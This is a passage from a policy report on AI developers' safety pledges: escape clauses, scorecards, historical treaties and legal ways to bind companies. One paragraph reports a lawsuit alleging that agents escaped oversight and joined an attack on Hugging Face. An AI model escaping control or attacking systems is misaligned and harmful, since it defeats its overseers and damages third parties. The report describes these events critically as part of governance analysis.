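The original design of these policies allowed exceptions when rivals were reckless. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, quotes METR's advice that companies should leave themselves some flexibility. Under that advice, a company could keep going if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way to stop them. But it should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

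Anthropic's first exception was narrower and applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government.

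Other companies wrote similar clauses in 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's condition was looser. The company said only that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

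Such clauses protect a careful company from being left behind, but they also let the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, three companies operate at 8, and a fourth releases a dangerous model at 2. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could drop to 3 if it judged that this added little risk. Each judgement might be reasonable on its own, but the three reductions together could add a lot of risk.

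The clauses also fit poorly with the Seoul commitments, which, in Freshfields' summary, contain no exception for bad behaviour by others. A commenter who tracks those commitments asked in *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me* whether policies with such disclaimers "really count as fulfilling a commitment". A company could reply that it sets its own limit, so it may define intolerable risk as the risk its model adds to what already exists. But under that definition, the promise becomes easier to keep as the company's rivals become more reckless.

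### The scorecard of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the newest independent scorecard. Reviewers graded nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in two areas relevant to promises about dangerous models.

| Company | Overall | Overall in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
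|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

These grades measure safety practices, not whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade but had never signed the White House commitments, and Anthropic came first even though it had withdrawn its best-known promise five months earlier. The institute also has its own position, having called for a pause in 2023.

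Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also reports that all four had reversed earlier bans on military use. Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The reviewers' finding fits that warning, but the other companies may have had their own reasons.

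### Did the promises change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise that did not change its behavior. Suppose six out of ten companies would have tested their models for dangerous abilities without promising to. If all ten promise to test and only those six do, a scorecard will show 60% compliance even though the promise had no effect.

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once, so they couldn't compare signatories with other companies or with their own past behaviour. Their results do suggest that some companies were already doing much of what they promised. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. All 16 companies reported what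 their models could do, but such reports also help advertise the models.

The Seoul commitments raise the same doubt. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the summit and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. All three therefore promised to produce something they largely had already. Anthropic credits its own example for the spread of these frameworks, but Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea in 2023, which could also explain the spread. By 2026, California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks, so publishing one is no longer good evidence that a company is acting on a voluntary promise.

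The best evidence that a promise changed behaviour comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritised filters that block dangerous requests largely because the policy required strong protection. Keeping the filters running required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, which was easier to secure because the goal was public and the company's leaders backed it. Karnofsky is not neutral, but he describes a specific mechanism and admits to doubts about whether the result was worth the effort.

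Karnofsky attributes most of this effect to the embarrassment of missing a public target, not to the threat of a pause. Embarrassment may be enough when a promise is easy to keep, and Anthropic introduced these safeguards at what it called reasonable cost. It is much less likely to hold a company to a long pause while rivals catch up. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

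## Did early agreements on other technologies last?

AI developers' promises are too recent to show whether early commitments last for decades, but older agreements give some evidence. Countries settled rules for Antarctica and outer space before anyone could exploit either, and biologists paused some of their own experiments about a year after they learned to splice genes. Two other cases help separate the effect of timing from other causes. The Moon Agreement of 1979 came early, but few countries joined it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted an industry that already existed.

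### Antarctica

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by 1959. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023). The United States and the Soviet Union each reserved the right to make a claim later.

The twelve countries that signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) promised to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, without military bases, weapons tests or nuclear explosions. They didn't settle who owned the land. No country had to give up a territorial claim, but while the treaty is in force, no country can make a new claim or do anything to strengthen an existing one.

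This freeze removed much of the reward for rushing. A country that built ten research stations might otherwise have argued that it now occupied the land. Under the freeze, stations create no right to the land, so a country that builds none does not weaken its legal position. In the two-player game, the freeze lowers the payoff of 4 for rushing alone. It worked best if adopted early, before more countries had built stations to support their claims.

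Breaches of the Antarctic Treaty are easy to spot. The founders, and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, can send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. All members must announce their expeditions and stations in advance. The treaty sets no penalties, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every country involved agrees. But the founders made leaving very slow. A dissatisfied founder had to wait 30 years before it could demand a review conference. If an amendment approved there had not taken effect after two years, the founder could give notice and leave two years later. The treaty came into force in 1961, so no founder could have left before about 1995.

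The founders of the Antarctic Treaty left out mining, which later became the most contentious issue. Members negotiated rules in the 1980s that would have allowed it, then agreed in 1991 to ban it. The treaty has lasted more than six decades and now has 56 members, but no country has had to close a profitable Antarctic mine to comply.

### Outer space and the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in space, bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body and bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union were then racing to land people on the Moon, and neither could be sure of arriving first. Each gave up the chance to claim territory that might have gone to its rival, which makes this the closest of the five cases to a choice behind a veil of uncertainty.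 The US Senate consented to the treaty unanimously, according to Defense Daily.

Compliance is harder to check in space than in Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit one another's bases on the Moon after giving reasonable notice, but it gives them no right to inspect satellites, where a country would hide an orbiting weapon. A member can leave on a year's notice, and the treaty sets no penalty for a breach. It still has 118 members, according to *Outer Space Treaty* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

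The Outer Space Treaty also left out an activity that might later become profitable. It forbids countries to claim territory but doesn't mention material that a company digs up. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract in space, and lawyers disagree about whether the law complies with the treaty.

The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), known as the Moon Agreement, was an attempt to settle in advance how the Moon's resources would be shared. It declares them "the common heritage of mankind", and its members promise to create a system for managing mining once it is "about to become feasible". The system must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploring the Moon.

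Few countries joined the Moon Agreement, and those that stayed out faced no penalty. It came into force in 1984, after Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay had ratified it, according to the United Nations' record. By January 2018 it had 18 members, and Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, notes that none of them had launched its own astronauts or planned to. Neither the United States nor Russia signed, mainly because of its wording on common heritage, according to the International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) defend the agreement and consider most of the criticism unjustified.

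The two space agreements are useful to compare because they have similar rules on visits and the same one-year notice for leaving, and countries wrote both long before anyone could mine the Moon. But members of the Outer Space Treaty only had to refrain from certain activities, while members of the Moon Agreement also had to share future gains under rules that nobody had written. Countries also knew more by the time of the Moon Agreement in 1979. American astronauts had already walked on the Moon, so it was fairly clear which countries might one day mine it and therefore have to share. That made it too late for countries to commit without knowing who was likely to lead.

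### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Some feared accidentally creating bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two types of experiment until an international conference could assess the danger. Everyone complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Berg and Singer aren't neutral, since both helped bring about the pause or the conference, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

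About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions matched to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks. Scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) write in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that precautions should be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improves.

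The scientists didn't know how dangerous their work was, but they had a good idea of whose research the rules would slow down. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes specialists who suspected that people from other fields would restrict theirs. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, joined the call for a pause in 1974 but demanded its end at Asilomar. He and Stanley Cohen, another of the eleven scientists who had called for the pause, were among the four or five people who voted against the final statement.

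Laboratories soon risked losing funding if they broke the rules. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, adopted the rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its support. The threat of outside control also helped. The evening before the vote, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson reports that this made them more determined to agree among themselves. Fredrickson later directed the NIH and led the committee that wrote its permanent rules, so he too had a stake in how these events were told.

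A weaker promise from the same period was kept less reliably. The NIH shared certain potentially dangerous viruses with outside researchers who signed a memorandum agreeing to take precautions, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them didn't keep to the agreement.

Outsiders also found it hard to tell whether laboratories were following the Asilomar rules. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the organisers explain that they dropped a section on compliance from the statement because participants hadn't discussed it and it mainly concerned American institutions. They instead attached an outline of a monitoring system to their report.

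In May 1977, researchers at the University of California announced that they had put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the researchers had admitted using bacteria not yet certified for such work. The experiment created no hazard, but even a small breach could give a laboratory an advantage over its competitors. Other scientists began to ask how the group had finished so quickly, since a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

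The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. It relaxed them because millions of experiments had caused no known harm to public health. Asilomar therefore doesn't show whether an early agreement would last in the hardest case, where the danger turns out to be real and the rewards for ignoring it keep growing.

### The ozone layer

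Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the original protocol, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), members promised to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol knew much more about who would bear the costs than the signatories of the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties had. CFCs were already on sale, and each country had to report how much it had produced and traded in 1986. The extent of the damage to the ozone layer was less certain, so the parties described their cuts as precautionary.

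The Montreal Protocol made staying out costly by restricting trade between members and outsiders. Within a year of its coming into force, members had to ban imports of CFCs from outsiders, and they agreed to later ban imports of products containing CFCs. Members also had less reason to export CFCs to outsiders. A country's official consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. If a country produced 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30 to another member, its consumption was 70. If it exported the 30 to an outsider instead, its consumption was 100, and it might exceed its limit.

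These measures became more powerful as membership grew. An outsider could bear to lose its sales to members if they bought a tenth of its CFCs, but not if they bought nine-tenths. Members could exempt a country that hadn't signed from the import bans if it obeyed the same limits and reported its data.

Members were less clear about what would happen to a country that joined and then cheated. They had to report their figures every year, but they put off deciding how to deal with breaches until their first meeting. They also made a concession to latecomers to the industry, letting developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay the cuts by ten years.

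The most unusual feature was that if members couldn't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority could impose deeper cuts on everyone, including countries that had voted against them. The countries in favour had to account for at least half of the members' consumption.

The limits in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) became much stricter through later amendments. Richer countries had to cut CFCs to 25% of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from essential uses. Members also added new chemicals, and the current list from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, includes hydrofluorocarbons. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to *Montreal Protocol* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

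There has been cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012. Later work traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The air samples revealed emissions that were missing from countries' own reports, but only after several years.

### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Main promise | Did the parties know who would gain? | Cost of breach or staying out | Could others see compliance? | Under later pressure |
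|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Peaceful use, and a freeze on claims | Partly, since some already had claims | No set penalty, but leaving took decades | Yes, by inspection anywhere at any time | Held, and members later banned mining |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No national claims, and no weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Only that it would probably be one of two countries | No set penalty | Partly, because satellites were exempt from inspection | Still in force, with a dispute over mining |
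| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Share the benefits of mining under rules to come | Largely | None for staying out | By visits to bases, which nobody has yet built | The leading space powers never joined |
| Asilomar rules, 1975 | Precautions that match the risk | Partly, since scientists knew their own plans | Possible loss of NIH funding | Poorly | One known early breach, then relaxed as fears faded |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Halve the use of CFCs | Largely | Trade bans for outsiders | Yes, by yearly reports and air samples | Members tightened it to a near-total ban |

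### Was it the timing?

The Moon Agreement failed despite its early start. The Montreal Protocol succeeded without one, even though it demanded the most of the five, because its members had to shrink a profitable industry. However, these five famous cases are not a fair sample, since people tend to forget agreements that quickly collapsed.

Low stakes explain a good deal of the success in Antarctica and space. In 1959 and 1967, countries gave up things they couldn't yet use, and most of those things are still hard to use. They might have behaved much the same without a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted without any right to inspect satellites. If nuclear weapons in orbit had offered a decisive advantage, a promise so hard to check would probably have come under much more strain. Each superpower also knew that the other could respond in kind.

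Easy inspection probably helped in Antarctica, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The Moon Agreement also lets members visit one another's bases, and that didn't attract the countries most likely to build them.

An explanation based on the role of the dominant powers fits the treaties better. The Antarctic Treaty came into force only after all twelve signatories had ratified it. The Outer Space Treaty needed five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled. Any five countries could bring the Moon Agreement into force, even if none was a leading space power. A threshold that names the important countries forces negotiators to find terms those countries will accept. The influence may also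 run the other way, because negotiators who already have the dominant powers' support can more safely require them to ratify.

Timing seems to have mattered most for getting agreements signed. The superpowers gave up claims to the Moon while either might have reached it first, but did not join a sharing agreement once the likely winners were clearer. The cases offer much less support for the idea that an early promise is kept better than a late one. Where parties were tempted to cheat, as with CFCs and the insulin gene, the agreements relied on trade bans and control over research money.

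### How AI developers compare

Private actors have rarely restrained a risky technology on their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar. Such restraint seems more likely when the risk is easy to see, the field is small, respected scientists and gatekeepers support restraint, and governments look ready to step in.

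Frontier developers meet several of these conditions. Only a few developers are at the frontier, some of their leading scientists have called for pacing, and governments have begun to regulate. The developers also still face some of the uncertainty that the superpowers faced in 1967.

AI companies already have more revenue at stake than biologists working on recombinant DNA had in 1974. Berg and Singer recall that useful products from the technology took longer than scientists had expected and became common only from the mid-1980s, so pausing put little revenue at risk. AI companies would be slowing down products they already sell. The biologists also depended on a public agency that could withdraw their grants, while AI companies depend largely on investors who want a return.

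The Antarctic freeze would be hard to copy for AI. Countries can agree that a research station gives its owner no right to the land, which removes the station's value as a claim, but an agreement among developers can't make a model less capable. If a developer trained a more capable model during a pause, its rivals could impose a penalty, but the developer would still have the model. Rivals would also find it harder to notice a secret training run than a base on the ice.

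The Montreal Protocol is more useful as a design. A pledge that a majority of signatories could tighten for everyone would prevent a single company from weakening its promise alone, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Developers could start with modest limits, which are easier to accept, and strengthen them as evidence of danger accumulated. They couldn't impose trade bans on outsiders, though governments could. Speed is also a problem. The original protocol gave countries almost eleven years to halve their use of CFCs, while the leading American AI developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

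## Can a developer make its promise legally binding?

A developer can make a promise legally binding, but some legal routes bind the company much more firmly than others. How firmly depends on who can sue, what they can win and whether the company can cancel the promise.

| Route | Who can sue | For what | How the company could undo the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a rival | The rival | Damages, or an order to keep the promise | With the rival's agreement |
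| Contract with a trustee | The trustee | The same | With the trustee's agreement |
| Money in escrow | Either side, if they disagree about a breach | Money already set aside | Only as the terms allow |
| Company charter or public-benefit status | Shareholders, sometimes only large ones | An order to the directors | By a vote of the board and shareholders |
| Consumer-protection law | Regulators, attorneys general and some customers | Refunds, court orders and sometimes penalties | By openly withdrawing the promise |
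| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | An order to comply | With the attorney general's agreement |
| Statute | Usually an attorney general or regulator | Fines | It can't repeal the law, but it may be able to rewrite the policy the law enforces |

### Contracts and deposits

American courts generally enforce a promise only if whoever made it gets something in return. A developer that announces on its website that it will pause development later has therefore probably not made a contract. Two rivals that exchange promises have made a contract, although competition law may forbid it.

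Suppose developers A and B agree to wait 60 days before using new models in their research, and A cheats. B can sue, but it has to prove how much it lost, which is very hard when the loss is a worse position in a race. Harm to the public doesn't count, because the public is not a party to the contract. A judge could order A to stop, but the order might come after A had won the race.

A developer could write the forfeit into a contract. American courts will enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but not if it is a punishment. In the two-player game, deterring a cheat who has a 0.25 chance of being caught takes a forfeit of more than 4. B loses only 3 when A rushes against it, so a court might refuse to enforce a forfeit that large. If the chance of being caught is 0.8, a forfeit of 1.25 is enough, which is well below B's loss. Better checks on rivals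 therefore reduce the forfeit needed and make it easier to defend in court.

A and B could make their promises to a charity set up for the purpose, which would stop them from releasing each other. The charity's trustees would have a legal duty to pursue its aims, so they couldn't properly release the developers just because both had changed their minds.

A developer could also put money in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it and hands it over if a stated event occurs. The developer then couldn't cheat and refuse to pay, though the two sides could still go to court over whether it had broken its promise. The deposit would have to be enormous. If cheating were worth $40 billion and A had an 80% chance of being caught, A would have to deposit more than $50 billion.

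A developer could deposit its own shares instead. This would take no cash, and the shares would become more valuable as the prize grew. In the game, suppose a developer that is caught rushing loses a fraction q of its payoff, and the chance of being caught is p. Rushing against a careful rival is then worth 4(1 − pq), which is less than the 3 it would earn by being careful once pq exceeds 25%. If the payoff for rushing alone rises to 10, pq has to exceed 70%, so even though the forfeit grows with the payoff, deterring the developer requires a larger q or p. The deposit also wouldn't deter a developer that expects its rival to rush, because rushing would still earn 1 − pq and being careful would earn 0.

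### Can directors promise away future profits?

Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who might object to a promise to give away billions. In their report on the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that American law would probably allow directors to make such a promise.

Their argument relies on the business judgment rule, under which courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, with good information and without a conflict of interest. Courts have also long accepted that gifts can be good for business. In 1953, for example, New Jersey's highest court upheld a manufacturer's $1,500 gift to Princeton University.

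However, in 1969 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, held that a corporate gift must be reasonable and used the federal limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide. That limit is now 10% of a company's taxable income. Donations under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets would exceed it once profits passed roughly 2% of gross world product.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors signed it. At that point a windfall is unlikely, while the benefits of signing begin immediately. This defence weakens over time. Directors could justify an expected cost of $650 million much more easily than one of $425 billion, the figure for a nearer and more likely windfall. Directors therefore have their own legal reason to sign early.

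Once a valid contract exists, later directors can't escape it by arguing that shareholders would be better off without it. They could break it and pay damages, but when the promise is to pay money, the damages are roughly the amount owed, so a breach saves little. This makes a promise to share profits easier to enforce than a promise to slow down. Enforcing it still requires someone who has the right to sue and is willing to use it, possibly against the richest company in history.

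### Charters and public benefit corporations

A company can also write a promise into its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates it. Despite its name, OpenAI's 2018 charter is a public statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Members of the public can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong, but shareholders can if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less.

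This form of company gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but it rarely forces them to. Directors who sincerely believed the public would benefit if their company stayed ahead could keep racing without breaching their duty. The status is also easy to give up. In Delaware, this requires only the approval of the board and a simple majority of the voting shares. Elon Musk's xAI, which was registered in Nevada, dropped its benefit status in 2024. A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly could give an outside trustee a veto over any change to a specific safety rule.

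### OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI is the best test of whether such promises last. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its certificate of incorporation dedicated it to the public benefit and ruled out private gain. In 2019 it needed more money for computing power, so it created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment became worth $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

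The cap was an early promise to share a windfall, and OpenAI put it into legal documents when profits on that scale seemed remote. It lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This stake was very valuable, but the terms were different from those OpenAI had originally promised.

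#### The attorneys general

State attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of California and Delaware before it could restructure. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes extensive negotiations and an investigation that lasted a year and a half. California obtained concessions on the use of charitable assets, on putting safety first and on keeping OpenAI in the state. Delaware's conditions included a stronger one, which lets a safety committee of the nonprofit stop a model's release.

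OpenAI can't cancel these terms by itself, and the officials who would enforce them have staff, legal powers and no stake in a rival company. But the attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to change its structure. They would have much less leverage over a developer that had been an ordinary company from the start.

#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the founding promises in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He claimed they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

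On 18 May 2026, a jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, but did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

The case therefore leaves open whether the founding promises were legally binding, but it shows how gradual change can defeat a lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. If a company abandons a promise gradually, those relying on the promise may not know when the breach began, and by the time they are sure, it may be too late to sue. A pledge can reduce this risk by requiring something on a fixed date, such as a yearly report, so that each missed date is a separate breach.

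Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also shows the drawback of relying on rivals for enforcement. OpenAI argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees away to build a competing business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury never reached that defence. Still, any developer that sued a competitor over a safety pledge could expect similar questions about its own conduct.

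### Promises as false advertising

A company that misleads the public about its safety practices can break consumer-protection law even if it never signed a contract. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has applied this law to privacy claims. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had deceived people by telling them they could keep their information private. The settlement put Facebook under a formal order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

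California is now applying the idea to AI. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

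No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on any promise. If the deception claim succeeds, companies will have to be much more careful about describing safeguards they don't have. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up when a company misleads many people.

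Consumer-protection law punishes false claims about the present much more effectively than it enforces promises about the future. A developer that says "we monitor every test" when it doesn't is deceiving people. One that says "we will pause if our safeguards fall behind" and later changes its mind has deceived people only if it never meant to pause, or if it keeps advertising the promise after abandoning it. Anthropic announced the change when it dropped its promise to pause, so a claim of deception would be hard to make. Stricter enforcement could also lead companies to promise less.

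### Putting a penalty behind a company's own policy

Legislators have given voluntary safety policies some legal force by requiring each developer to publish one and penalising any developer that doesn't follow its own.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), applies most strictly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

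New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
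|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company must follow** | Its own published framework | Its own published framework | The AI Act, with the code as one way to comply |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
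| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The American penalties are tiny compared with what is at stake. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a millionth of that. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's own analysis, and New York made a similar cut. A European fine could be large enough to matter, since a company with annual sales of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

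A second weakness is that SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their frameworks but not for revising them. A developer that makes a major change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore legally drop a promise to pause, just as Anthropic did under its own procedure. Developers can also keep their most demanding promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

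Vague wording is a problem for legally binding promises too. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required for that model and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The law also excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

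The people most likely to notice a breach can do little about it in court. A rival can't sue for the penalty. Employees who report dangers can sue if the company retaliates, but they can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

The European code comes closer to a commitment that a company can't cancel. Under its safety chapter, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk and agrees not to go ahead with a model that fails them. This resembles the Seoul promise, but with a regulator that can question the company's judgement. A signatory that left the code would have to show the Commission that it met the AI Act's requirements in some other way. It would have to keep its models off the European market to escape the Act itself.

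### The White House Accord

The most prominent American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. President Donald Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

The accord sets out four layers of control, as Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

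1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes making sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

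None of the layers requires a company to slow down or to hold back a dangerous model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty, though it acknowledges that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The comparison does not fit Buchanan and Tullock's account, because a constitution takes away the players' power to ignore the rules and the accord does not.

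The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, California's attorney general imposed a legal duty on OpenAI by serving it with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, as part of the investigation that led to the November lawsuit.

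The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

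The dates are an improvement because anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor by the new year. But Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair because a company under pressure could hire the most lenient auditor it could find.

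The accord could still gain some legal force without an act of Congress. If a company copied the four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for ignoring them, at least until it rewrote the framework. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor could also be sued for deception.

### What Congress might do

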